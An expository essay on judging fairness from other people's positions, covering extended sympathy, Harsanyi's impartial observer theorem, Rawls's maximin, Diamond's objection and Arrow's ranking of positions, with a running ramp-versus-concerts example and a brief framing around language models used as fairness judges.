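# Judging Fairness from Other People's Positions: Extended Sympathy, Empathetic Preferences and AI Judges

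## What does it mean to judge an outcome from another person's position?

Extended sympathy is economists' name for judging that it would be better to be one person than another, such as a woman with a bad back and a steady job rather than a healthy man who is out of work. The comparison includes everything that comes with being each person. Parents judge this way when they decide which child needs help more, and so do committees that hand out grants. The American economist Kenneth Arrow discussed it under this name in the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963), where he noted that it has a long history in moral writing and that many everyday judgments about welfare rest on it. Economists and philosophers have since used it to compare how well off different people are and to derive rules for choosing fairly among them.

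People now also put such questions to language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue the text they are given. The text a user gives a model is called a prompt. An AI judge is a language model prompted to choose the fairer outcome for a group of people or to divide something fairly among them. Whether it can judge as extended sympathy requires depends on whether its answers reflect the relevant differences between people and no others.

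### States and positions

Suppose a grant can pay for a ramp or for concerts, but not both. Ana uses a wheelchair, and Ben loves music. A *social state* is a full description of how things are for everyone under one option. This choice has two social states, which we can call "ramp" and "concerts". A *position*, written (x, i), means being person i in state x. Two states and two people make four positions: (ramp, Ana), (ramp, Ben), (concerts, Ana) and (concerts, Ben).

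In an ordinary preference, Ana compares (ramp, Ana) with (concerts, Ana). With extended sympathy, an observer can also compare two people's positions, such as (ramp, Ana) and (concerts, Ben). In *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social*, the Spanish translation of a 1978 paper, Arrow (2014) writes the judgment as "individual i in state x is better off than individual j in state y" and assigns a number, u(x, i), to each position. An observer's *extended preference* is their ranking of all the positions.

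For Arrow, a person's position includes everything that affects their satisfaction. He thinks the list of goods should include not just wine but also the capacity to enjoy it and tell one bottle from another. Nobody can transfer that capacity to a neighbour, which limits what a society can do, but people can still rank a life with the capacity above a life without it. By the same reasoning, Ana's wheelchair and Ben's ear for music are as much a part of their positions as their incomes are.

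Now let an observer who knows both people well judge the four positions on a single scale:

| | Ramp | Concerts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 30 |
| Ben | 70 | 100 |

The hard part of the theory is explaining where an observer could get such numbers. If someone has them, interpreting them depends on a few ideas from economics.

### Orderings, utilities, levels and gains

A person's preference ordering ranks options from better to worse, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the two conditions that economists usually impose on it. The person must be able to compare any two options, and if they find x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, they must also find x at least as good as z.

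Utility numbers are *ordinal* when only their order matters, so Ben's 70 and 100 could be replaced by 1 and 2 without losing any information. They are *cardinal* when the sizes of the gaps matter too. The usual way to get cardinal numbers comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who derived them from a person's choices among lotteries (gambles with known chances). For example, a traveller might like the seaside best, a city break next and staying at home least. We assign 100 to the seaside and 0 to home, then offer her a choice between the city for certain and a lottery that sends her to the seaside with probability p and leaves her at home otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.6, the city gets 60, since 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

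The 100 and the 0 were arbitrary. Her choices fit equally well with 35 for the seaside, 5 for home and 23 for the city, because the zero point and unit of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility can be chosen freely, much as they differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. On either scale, the city's utility for her is six tenths of the way from home's to the seaside's, but this does not show how much any of these outcomes matters to her compared with how much it matters to somebody else.

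A comparison between people can concern levels or gains. Levels are about who is better off. In the table Ana with the ramp, at 50, is worse off than Ben without his concerts, at 70. Gains are about how much each person stands to win or lose: the ramp is worth 20 to Ana, and the concerts are worth 30 to Ben. Arrow writes a comparison of gains as

u(x, i) − u(y, i) = k[u(x, j) − u(y, j)],

which means that the move from y to x makes k times as much difference to i as to j. Ignoring direction, since the two of them want opposite things, k is 1.5 for Ben against Ana.

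How two people's levels compare doesn't determine how their gains compare, or vice versa. Squaring every number in the table keeps the four positions in the same order, but it changes Ana's stake from 20 to 1,600 and Ben's from 30 to 5,100, which is more than three times Ana's. Subtracting 60 from both of Ben's original numbers leaves the stakes at 20 and 30, but it puts Ben at 10 if the town builds the ramp, far below Ana. A plain ranking of positions, which is all that basic extended sympathy provides, gives only levels. To compare gains as well, an observer must also rank the gaps between positions, or rank lotteries over positions, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed.

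### Why economists distrusted comparisons between people

For much of the twentieth century, most economists would have refused to fill in the table because they saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) begins with a passage in which the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons makes this objection. He argued that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same in every direction. If both of Ana's numbers are multiplied by a thousand, she still prefers the ramp to the concerts and would still accept and refuse exactly the same lotteries.

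Lionel Robbins turned this doubt into a rule of method. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he told economists to take each person's scale of valuations as given, because as economists they cannot examine what lies behind it. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* credits the book with the lasting view of economics as an axiomatic and value-free science. A statement that Ana needs the money more than Ben fits badly into such a science. The timing helped Robbins, because economists in the 1930s were learning to replace measured satisfaction with indifference curves, which join bundles of goods that a buyer likes equally and require only an ordering. After that, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most of the profession accepted that no one can know anything of another person's mind. Arrow started from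 the same view, remarking in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's seems to make no sense (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and the framework of his impossibility theorem accordingly uses only each person's own ordering.

Robbins thought the disagreement over comparing people's utilities mattered less than his readers believed. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called its practical implications "very slender". The implications are greater for a theory of fairness. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, writes that rational ethics would have little or no substance left if the common view were true that nobody can sensibly compare the utility units of different people.

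People also go on making these comparisons, often without disagreement. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey opens his *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) with two children and one can to open for lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while his sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and can take or leave clam chowder. Both children accept this description, which makes the chowder the obvious choice. They have compared how much each would gain, and no one there finds the comparison meaningless.

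Jevons's argument proves that a person's choices among options for herself can never determine how strong her feelings are relative to another person's. His successors took more from it than that. It does not rule out other evidence, such as what people say about their lives or what their bodies need, and it does not apply to a judgment that someone makes about two positions at once.

### Ranking both people's shares together

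In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966), which had circulated in an earlier form in 1957, the philosopher Patrick Suppes considers two people and everything that might happen to either of them. Each person ranks all of these consequences, his own and the other's, in a single list. Suppes writes that a man should judge it better that an equally well-off neighbour receive a thousand dollars than that he himself receive fifty. Suppes admitted that he could not define this "better than" formally, and he took it as a starting point, as mechanics takes force.

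From the list he derives a relation, "more just than", that requires only comparisons of levels. One outcome is more just than another if each person's share in it ranks at least as high as their share in the other outcome, and at least one share ranks strictly higher. It is also more just if this holds after the two people swap shares in the other outcome. For example, an outcome worth 60 to Ana and 90 to Ben is more just than one worth 80 to Ana and 55 to Ben, because Ben's 90 is higher than Ana's 80 and Ana's 60 is higher than Ben's 55.

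It also leaves many choices open, including the grant. The ramp yields 50 and 70, and the concerts yield 30 and 100. Because the concerts contain both the best position and the worst, neither outcome ranks above the other, however the shares are paired. Choosing between them requires a further rule, such as adding up the values or looking to the person who is worst off. Suppes acknowledged this limitation and thought his theory dealt with perhaps only a small part of the two-person games he was considering.

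Near the end of the paper he describes a variant that comes closer than anything else in it to an AI judge. Two people in conflict appoint an arbitrator whom they both trust, and the arbitrator ranks all the consequences by what he knows of their needs and wants. Why not simply ask him which outcome is fairest? Suppes replies that single shares can be much easier to rank than whole outcomes. Say one person may go to Hawaii or New York and the other to Florida or Chicago. The arbitrator may have no trouble ranking the trips in the order Hawaii, Florida, New York, Chicago, and still be at a loss whether Hawaii for the first person with Chicago for the second is fairer than New York with Florida. (Suppes's own rule would not help him with that pair either, since it too sets the best and the worst share against the two in the middle.)

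The arbitrator works from the parties' needs and wants. In the original version, by contrast, two people change places, and Suppes insists that each becomes a different player in the game without their exchanging personal attributes.

### Three ways of putting oneself in her place

People use the phrase "standing in another person's shoes" for three different acts. Suppose the observer is a man who can walk and loves music.

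He may imagine *her place with his own tastes*. This is Suppes's exchange, taken literally: the observer occupies Ana's seat and brings along his own likings, needs and abilities. He asks what he, as he is, would want there. (He could also go halfway, and imagine the wheelchair while keeping his passion for concerts. That would improve his estimate of the ramp and leave him wrong about what music is worth to her.)

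He may instead imagine being in *her place with her tastes*, as Harsanyi asked. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) quotes a passage in which Harsanyi's observer imagines himself in the other's position and also supposes that he "had his taste, his education, his social background, his cultural values". One of Harsanyi's illustrations compares a meal of meat, eaten by someone with the observer's present palate, with a meal of fish, eaten by someone with an entirely different palate. Whether anyone can do this completely is disputed, but the aim is to value the outcome by Ana's wants and needs, not the observer's.

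Or he may *care about her* and want her life to go well. Adler, a legal scholar who works on the measurement of well-being, reserves the word sympathy for this attitude and uses empathy for the capacity to take up someone else's perspective. "Extended sympathy" is a misnomer in Adler's usage, because the judgment it refers to doesn't require affection. Adler points to a survey by the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which describes a judgment of extended sympathy as a judgment that it is better to be in your own position in one state than in somebody else's in another. In Binmore's terms, an *empathetic preference* is a preference between being one person in one situation and another person in another, held without caring for either, while a *sympathetic preference* reflects care for another person's good.

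Someone can easily care about another person without imagining her position accurately, or the reverse. A good salesman can know exactly what a customer would give up for a quieter house and not care how her life goes. A devoted uncle can buy his niece concert tickets every year because he cannot imagine anyone not wanting them. The salesman is the better guide to what a position is worth, although few people would want him to make the final decision.

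### The observer who keeps his own tastes

Suppose the music lover decides on the grant in good faith by imagining himself in each place with his own tastes. He values a ramp at 70 and concerts at 100 in both Ana's place and Ben's, so his method treats them as agreeing when they want opposite things. The concerts win by 200 to 140 if he adds the values, and by 100 to 70 if he looks to whoever is worst off. They are also more just by Suppes's relation, because both shares are higher. Every rule that favours an option when everyone does better under it will choose the concerts.

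With the correct values, the choice of rule matters. The concerts still rank higher under addition, but only by 130 to 120, while the ramp ranks higher, by 50 to 30, if we compare how the worst-off person fares. So under addition the observer reaches the right answer by luck. Suppose Ana's life without the ramp were harder, worth 15 instead of the 30 in the table. The correct totals would then be 120 for the ramp and 115 for the concerts, and the ramp would rank higher under both rules. The observer would still write down 70 and 100 for her, because he used no information about Ana. He did not favour Ben over her, since he gave both positions the same attention and weight.

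## How does Harsanyi turn imagined positions into a rule of fair choice?

The music lover was impartial between Ana and Ben, but he misjudged Ana's position because he valued it by his own tastes. Harsanyi's theory grew out of his objections to a similar observer, whom the economist William Vickrey described in 1945. Vickrey asked which of several economies a person would choose to join if he knew how each distributed income but had "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it". This person faces a gamble over incomes, and if his choices among gambles follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, he will rank the economies by the average utility of the incomes in them, because an expected utility with equal chances is an average.

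The utilities in that average are all his own. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that Vickrey gets a single ranking for everybody only by assuming that they all have the same preferences among gambles. A cautious person and a bold one would rank the economies differently. Mongin also objects on moral grounds that someone who doesn't know his place but keeps his own preferences has not stepped far enough outside himself to judge for others.

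Harsanyi wrote his first paper, a two-page article from 1953, as a student in Sydney. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, he wanted to refute economists who denied that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility had any significance for social welfare. He proposed that a judgment about society is impartial if the person making it is in "complete ignorance of what his own position" would be. Mongin and Pivato (2018) observe in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that if a poor man recommends a distribution that heavily favours the poor, nobody else can tell whether he is being fair or looking after himself. There is no such doubt if he doesn't know that he is poor.

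In 1953 Harsanyi's observer was still hard to tell apart from Vickrey's. Harsanyi made the decisive change in a footnote to a 1955 paper, where he required the observer to judge each position by "the attitudes and tastes of the individual actually holding this position". In his 1977 book he made this requirement a formal premise and extended the argument from incomes to all kinds of social states.

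### The argument in steps

Harsanyi's observer ranks *lotteries over positions*. One such lottery gives her 4 chances in 7 of being Ben with his concerts and 3 chances in 7 of being Ana without her ramp. Harsanyi assumes that she can compare any two such lotteries and that her preferences among them obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. She can then give each position a number, v(x, i), as the traveller did for the city break.

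Say she gives 100 to (concerts, Ben), the best of the four positions, and 30 to (concerts, Ana), the worst. If she is indifferent between being Ben with the ramp and the lottery just described, then (ramp, Ben) is worth 4/7 × 100 + 3/7 × 30 = 70. If being Ana with the ramp is as good to her as 2 chances in 7 of the best position and 5 in 7 of the worst, (ramp, Ana) is worth 50. So this is one answer to where the numbers in the table could come from. They record what risk of one life the observer would run for a chance of another. (Amartya Sen disputed that such numbers also measure how well off people are.)

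The *acceptance principle* requires the observer to rank prospects as Ana does when they would all make her Ana, and as Ben does when they would all make her Ben. Since Ana prefers the ramp, the observer must give (ramp, Ana) a higher number than (concerts, Ana). The principle also covers risky prospects. Suppose the town could build a smaller ramp, and Ana thought it exactly as good as an even gamble between the full ramp and the concerts. The observer would then have to value it at 40 in Ana's position, halfway between 30 and 50. Harsanyi defended the principle as consumer's sovereignty, meaning that each person's own preferences are the basic standard for what a situation is worth to them. He assumed that an observer can adopt those preferences in imagination, which many of his critics doubt.

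The last premise turns her preferences into moral judgments. To compare two social states, she imagines that she will live in one of them with an *equal chance of being each person*, and asks which she would rather enter. With n people, entering state x means having a chance of 1/n of each position (x, i). The value of that lottery is its expected utility:

W(x) = (1/n)[v(x, 1) + v(x, 2) + … + v(x, n)].

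This is the impartial observer theorem. An observer who meets these conditions ranks social states by average utility, and the utilities in the average represent the preferences of the people concerned. For the grant she calculates

W(ramp) = ½ × 50 + ½ × 70 = 60,

W(concerts) = ½ × 30 + ½ × 100 = 65,

and she picks the concerts. She does so knowing that she may turn out to be Ana at 30, the worst position of the four.

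Her margin of 5 depends only on how much each person gains or loses. The concerts add 30 to Ben's value and take 20 from Ana's, and half the difference is 5. If Ben were 60 points better off under both options, at 130 and 160, the margin would be the same.

### What the observer adds to people's own preferences

Ana's and Ben's preferences do not settle the choice by themselves. The philosophers Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, go through the derivation for two people and keep each person's own scale apart from the observer's. Suppose we score Ana's own preferences from 0 for the concerts to 1 for the ramp, and Ben's from 0 for the ramp to 1 for the concerts. On these scales both options average one half. To break the tie, the observer has to decide where the ends of each person's scale lie on hers:

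v(x, Ana) = 30 + 20 × Ana's own utility,

v(x, Ben) = 70 + 30 × Ben's own utility.

Acceptance requires the observer to respect the spacing within each scale, but she chooses the values 30, 20, 70 and 30 herself. A different observer might think Ana's life without the ramp is worth only 10. She would then stretch Ana's scale to run from 10 to 50, and the ramp would win by 60 to 55. Both observers satisfy every premise so far.

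Harsanyi thought that with enough psychological knowledge, all observers would arrive at the same numbers. Mongin shows that the theorem needs this as an extra premise, which he calls uniformity of extended preference. Without it, each observer has their own average, and the mathematics gives no way to choose among them.

### A version that asks less of the observer

Harsanyi requires the observer to have preferences over a vast range of lotteries, including odd ones like the 4-in-7 chance of being Ben. Karni and Weymark (1998), in *An informationally parsimonious impartial observer theorem*, require preferences only over lotteries that give her an equal chance of being each person. These lotteries differ only in the future she would face as each person. The pair (p, q) denotes the prospect in which she has an even chance of being Ana or Ben, facing p if she is Ana and q if she is Ben, where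 p and q are social states or lotteries over social states.

The observer's preferences over these equal-chance prospects must obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and satisfy what Karni and Weymark call the strong principle of acceptance. Under this principle, if two prospects differ only in the lottery that one person faces, the observer ranks them as that person does (Mori 2026, *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*). If both conditions hold, a sum of the individuals' utilities represents her preferences.

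Why a sum? Let R be the ramp and C the concerts, and consider two ways of tossing a coin. One toss decides between (R, R) and (C, C), and the other between (R, C) and (C, R). In the prospect (R, C) she gets the ramp if she is Ana and the concerts if she is Ben. No real town could offer that, but she can still rank it. Under either toss, if she turns out to be Ana she has an even chance of the ramp and the concerts, and the same is true if she turns out to be Ben. The two tosses therefore amount to a single prospect, and their expected utilities must be equal. Writing V for the observer's utility, we have

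V(R, R) + V(C, C) = V(R, C) + V(C, R).

With the numbers from the table, this is 60 + 65 = 75 + 50. Rearranging gives

V(R, R) − V(C, R) = V(R, C) − V(C, C),

so the ramp adds the same amount in the event that she is Ana, whatever she would face as Ben. Her utility must then split into one part for Ana and one for Ben, and acceptance makes each part a utility function for that person. The adding comes from the arithmetic of probability, and at no point did anyone assume that totals matter morally.

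### Taking the premises away

*Acceptance* is the only premise that requires the observer to find out what Ana wants. Without it, he could judge like the music lover, who gives himself an equal chance of each place and obeys the axioms but averages his own utilities instead of Ana's and Ben's.

If we drop *equal chances* and keep the rest, we get a weighted average. Someone who thinks it 70 percent likely that she will be Ana values the ramp at 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 = 56 and the concerts at 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51. She switches from the concerts to the ramp once the chance of being Ana passes 60 percent. Harsanyi justified equal chances by Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities are treated as equally likely if we have no idea which is true. Many people who accept probability theory reject that principle. In Mongin's version, each observer has her own subjective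 probabilities, so the individuals' weights are generally unequal and differ between observers.

One could defend equal chances on moral grounds, as a way of counting everybody equally. Mongin does not think this is morally wrong, but he objects that it assumes much of what the theorem was supposed to prove. That is a serious problem for Harsanyi, who wanted to derive utilitarianism from a choice made in ignorance. It matters much less to somebody who only wants a fair procedure, because they would want equal weight for each person anyway.

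Harsanyi's result depends most on the *expected utility* premise. An observer who rejects it might give extra weight to the worse of the positions she could land in. Mongin and Pivato describe a family of rules that do this, related to the Gini index of inequality. One such rule for two people multiplies the lower value by three, adds the higher value and divides by four. The ramp then scores (3 × 50 + 70)/4 = 55 and the concerts (3 × 30 + 100)/4 = 47.5. This observer chooses the ramp, even though she is as ignorant of her identity as Harsanyi's observer and respects Ana's and Ben's preferences just as much.

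### Harsanyi's other theorem

The 1955 paper also contains a second result, the social aggregation theorem, which people often confuse with the impartial observer theorem. In this one nobody imagines being anybody else. Harsanyi assumes that each individual's preferences among risky social prospects obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the social ranking of those prospects obeys them too. He links the two with a Pareto condition. In the form Mongin and Pivato use, if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent as well, and if some people prefer one prospect and nobody prefers the other, so does society. The social ranking must then take the form

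W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where p is a social prospect, Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility from it, the a's are positive weights and b is a constant.

Harsanyi thought this theorem revealed less about the nature of morality but rested on "much weaker—almost trivial—philosophical assumptions". However, it doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. With equal weights on the numbers in the table, the concerts win by 130 to 120. If Ana counts double, the ramp wins by 170 to 160. Neither choice violates the Pareto condition, since Ana and Ben disagree. In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that each observer would use her own weights. In the impartial observer theorem, he uses imagined positions to make the comparison between people that the Pareto condition can't provide.

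Mori has recently proposed another source for the weights, the concern that people already show for one another. He replaces the Pareto condition with the requirement that society defer to a person whenever only that person's own outcome is at stake. Under further conditions, society's ratio of one person's weight to another's must be the geometric mean of the ratios its members use. Suppose that in a town of three, Ana weighs her own interests four times as heavily as Ben's, a neighbour weighs Ana's twice as heavily as Ben's, and Ben weighs the two equally. The town should then weigh Ana's interests twice as heavily as Ben's, because the cube root of 4 × 2 × 1 is 2. The approach is demanding because it requires everyone to care at least a little about everyone else and to agree with each person about what is good for that person.

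Everyone also has to agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato prove that the aggregation theorem fails if two people differ in both their utilities and their beliefs. They trace the failure to "spurious unanimity". For instance, two people might both support a risky project because each expects a different result and hopes to gain from it, even though at least one of them has the odds wrong.

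### Why Rawls gave priority to the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they were. In his "original position", they decide on the basic rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their class, talents and aims. Rawls concluded that they would give priority to the worst off. He was comparing shares of goods such as income and wealth, not utilities. The same priority applied to the table would favour the ramp, because Ana is the worst off either way and has 50 with the ramp but 30 without it.

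Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how a person should choose when she doesn't know which position she will occupy. Rawls denied that the parties have any basis for estimating their chances of ending up in a given position. He therefore rejected the assumption of equal chances, along with any use of probabilities or expected utility. Because the parties are settling the terms of their whole lives, he thought they would not risk a decent minimum for the chance of something better. So they choose the arrangement whose worst possible outcome is best, a rule known as maximin.

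In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that people in the original position should maximise expected utility instead. For example, someone who judged every choice by its worst outcome would not cross a quiet road to collect a fortune, since a car might hit her on the way. Rawls had already distinguished the maximin criterion for a fair distribution from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He called them "two very different things" and set out to defend the criterion without relying on the rule.

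If that separation holds, Harsanyi's examples count against the rule but not the criterion. A person who declines to cross the road gives up a likely benefit to avoid a small risk, and both the benefit and the risk are her own. When the town pays for the concerts, however, Ana bears the loss and Ben gets the gain. An observer who might have been either of them can accept Ana's loss as part of a good gamble, but the real Ana gets nothing in return for it.

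Some views lie between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Mongin notes that Rawls's followers tend to reject all of Harsanyi's assumptions together, although one can give up equal chances and keep probabilities, or keep equal chances and give up expected utility. One compromise that Mongin and Pivato mention averages the lowest utility with the sum of all utilities, which gives the ramp (50 + 120)/2 = 85 and the concerts (30 + 130)/2 = 80.

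### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection that applies even when people's needs are equal. Suppose the local clinic has one dose of a medicine that Ana and Ben need equally. For each of them, life is worth 100 with the dose and 0 without it. The doctor can give the dose to Ana or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

| | Give it to Ana | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
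| Ana's expected utility | 100 | 50 |
| Ben's expected utility | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between the two. Diamond thought the coin toss better, because it gives Ben a "fair shake", and concluded that expected utility theory is the wrong theory for social choices. He aimed the example at the aggregation theorem, but it works equally well against the impartial observer. The decision theorist Mark Machina later told a similar story about a mother with one present and two children, who would rather draw lots than give the present to either child outright. Expected utility theory rules out her preference, because if giving the present to one child is as good as giving it to the other, any lottery between the two must be equally good.

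Harsanyi's first answer was that someone judging for society should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen replied that this begs the question, since Diamond's example challenges those standards. Harsanyi's more fundamental answer was that "the great lottery of life" has already given everybody an equal chance of being Ana or Ben. Seen from before that lottery, giving the dose to Ana is already a fair draw, and a coin toss would not make it fairer.

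It is hard to imagine this satisfying Ben, who has no memory of the draw. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, built a theory around his side of the argument. They distinguish the imaginary risk of being one person or another, which they call accidents of birth, from the real risks that people face once they are who they are, which they call life chances. Harsanyi treated the two as interchangeable. He did so without saying it, by applying the independence axiom of expected utility theory to every mixture of the two kinds of risk. (Independence is the rule that mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into two others does not change which of them is better.)

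Grant and colleagues apply the axiom more narrowly. The observer obeys it for lotteries over who she will be, since those are the risks she faces herself. Each individual obeys it for lotteries over what will happen, and the observer takes on the individuals' preferences through acceptance. Their proof also assumes that the options under consideration always leave some disagreement, so that whenever one person prefers an option, somebody else prefers the alternative. The observer's ranking then has the form

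V(z, ℓ) = z₁φ₁(U₁(ℓ)) + z₂φ₂(U₂(ℓ)) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ(ℓ)).

Here zᵢ is the chance of being person i, and Uᵢ(ℓ) is that person's expected utility from the real lottery ℓ. Each φᵢ is an increasing function that converts the person's utility into the observer's. If the observer is indifferent between accidents of birth and life chances, every φᵢ is a straight line and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. She prefers life chances or is indifferent exactly when every φᵢ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

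For example, let φ(U) be 10 times the square root of U for both people. Giving the dose to Ana is worth (100 + 0)/2 = 50 to the observer, as before. With the coin toss, Ana and Ben each have an expected utility of 50, which φ converts to about 71. The toss is therefore worth about 71 to the observer, who now prefers it, as Diamond wanted.

The change has less effect on the grant decision. When there is no real risk, the observer's value for each position is φᵢ of that person's utility, so if her values are still those in the table, the ramp still averages 60 and the concerts 65. Harsanyi's observer would value a coin toss between them at 62.5. To apply the square-root function, we can set Ana's own utilities at 25 for the ramp and 9 for the concerts, and Ben's at 49 and 100, which φ converts into the table's 50, 30, 70 and 100. The coin toss is then worth about 63.8, still less than the concerts.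 An observer can care about fair chances in this way without giving Ana any priority for being worse off.

The functions can also differ between people, which lets the observer allow for how well each person copes with risk. If uncertainty troubles Ana more than Ben, the observer may prefer facing a gamble as Ben to facing the same gamble as Ana. But this can also undermine Diamond's case for the coin toss. Grant and colleagues imagine a society in which everyone dreads uncertainty, judged by an observer who hardly minds it. She might want people's fates settled by the time they are born, and so prefer that the doctor simply name someone instead of tossing a coin. Their axioms permit a preference for the coin toss, but anyone who thinks the toss is fairer has to add that judgment separately.

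Some egalitarians would not raise this objection. Mongin and Pivato take an example from Adler and the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, in which one policy gives Ana 3 and Ben 1 for certain, while another tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets nothing. The coin toss equalises their expected utilities, at 2 each, but either result leaves them further apart than the safe policy does. Adler and Sanchirico prefer the safe policy, and they urge policymakers to attend to "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". On their view, tossing a coin for the clinic's medicine is no improvement, because the loser goes without it, as Ben would have.

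## What did Arrow gain from extended sympathy, and why did he doubt it?

Harsanyi's average needs numbers, and so do the rules that give extra weight to worse positions or to fair chances. An observer who can only rank positions from better to worse cannot use any of them. Arrow asked what such an observer could still work out, first in a short 1977 paper, "Extended Sympathy and the Possibility of Social Choice", and then in a longer 1978 version. He found that a ranking of positions, together with a few conditions that seem mild, comes close to implying that the worst off should have priority. This was a gain because he had proved in 1951 that no acceptable social ranking can be derived from people's separate rankings of social states.

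### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the town could also spend the grant on a playground, and a third resident, Cleo, has a say. Ana ranks the options ramp, playground, concerts. Ben ranks them concerts, ramp, playground, and Cleo ranks them playground, concerts, ramp. If they vote on two options at a time, the ramp beats the playground, the playground beats the concerts, and the concerts beat the ramp, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences run in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century.

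Arrow showed that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. With more than two options, no method of turning individual rankings into a ranking for society meets all five of his conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in their now standard form. The method must work whatever the individuals' rankings are. It must always produce a ranking and never a circle. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too. There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society always shares. Finally, society's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, so Cleo cannot change the order of the ramp and the concerts by changing her mind about the playground.

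The method uses only one ranking per person. Arrow's 1950 statement of the result, which Dourado quotes in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, begins "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". Society's ranking must therefore stay the same if we replace Ana's utility numbers with any others in the same order, and independently do the same to Ben's. For example, we could multiply Ana's 50 and 30 by ten and leave Ben's 70 and 100 alone. Ben would then be worse off than Ana, and a rule that helps whoever is worst off would switch from the ramp to the concerts, so the framework excludes that rule. Knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help if nobody can compare one person's feelings with another's. Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility still holds when every individual has cardinal utilities without interpersonal comparisons.

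According to Suzumura (1994), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Extended Sympathy Type*, Arrow had been so strict because he wanted to use only observable differences, and he thought no observable choice lay behind a comparison between people. By 1978 he had a broader view of what counts as a choice. Arrow points out that a sick man prefers to be well whether or not a treatment exists. If one existed, we could ask whether he would buy it, but he has the preference anyway. A ranking of positions that nobody can exchange is hypothetical in the same way.

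### One ranking of positions

The observer now has a single list, from best to worst:

(concerts, Ben), (ramp, Ben), (ramp, Ana), (concerts, Ana).

We can still change the numbers, but only by treating everyone's alike. Squaring the whole table is harmless because it keeps the four positions in order. Multiplying Ana's numbers alone would lift her above Ben and throw away what the observer knows. Arrow's first condition, *co-ordinal invariance*, expresses this. If one increasing function g turns every u(x, i) into u′(x, i) = g[u(x, i)], society's ranking of the states stays the same. The rule must still rank the states whatever the list of positions looks like. The other conditions are:

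- *Binary relevance.* Society's ranking of two states depends only on how people fare in those two. This is Arrow's old independence condition, adapted to positions.
- *Anonymity.* If Ana and Ben exchange all their utility numbers, society's ranking does not change. This asks for much more than the absence of a dictator.
- *Strong Pareto.* If nobody is worse off in x than in y, and somebody is better off, society prefers x.
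- *Elimination of indifferent individuals.* If someone fares equally well in every state, society's ranking doesn't depend on how well that is.
- *Minimal equity.* There is at least one case in which a person who is better off than all the others in both states disagrees with all of them and does not get his way.

The fourth of these matters more than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a voting method called median grading, in which people grade the options on a common scale and the option with the highest middle grade wins. We can apply the same idea to positions. Suppose Cleo's life is equally good with the ramp or the concerts. If she is the worst off of the three under both options, the middle position is Ana's each time, and the ramp wins. If she is the best off under both, the middle position is Ben's, and the concerts win. The decision therefore depends on how well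 off Cleo is, even though she has no stake in it.

Plain maximin has a similar fault, since it produces a tie whenever Cleo is worst off under both options. This example shows that maximin doesn't meet the condition, although Arrow writes that it does. Leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next-worst positions, meets it.

### Why only two rules survive

Arrow sketches the proof for two people. Ben is better off than Ana whichever option the town picks, but they disagree about which to choose. Suppose the rule favours the ramp, which Ana prefers. In another town, Dev is better off than Eli either way, but Dev does better with a pool and Eli with a library. Their four positions therefore fall in the same order as Ben's and Ana's. Binary relevance lets us ignore every other option in that town, and anonymity lets us put Ana and Ben in place of Eli and Dev. Arrow also derives from his conditions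 that the options' names cannot matter. That leaves only the numbers for the four positions, and a single increasing function will turn one town's numbers into the other's. So the rule must favour the library, which Eli prefers.

By the same reasoning, a rule that chose the concerts for Ana and Ben would have to favor the better-off person in every such disagreement. A rule also could not treat all such disagreements as ties. If it did, the concerts would tie with both the original ramp, worth 70 to Ben, and an improved ramp worth 80 to him. The two ramps would then tie with each other, although strong Pareto ranks the improved one higher.

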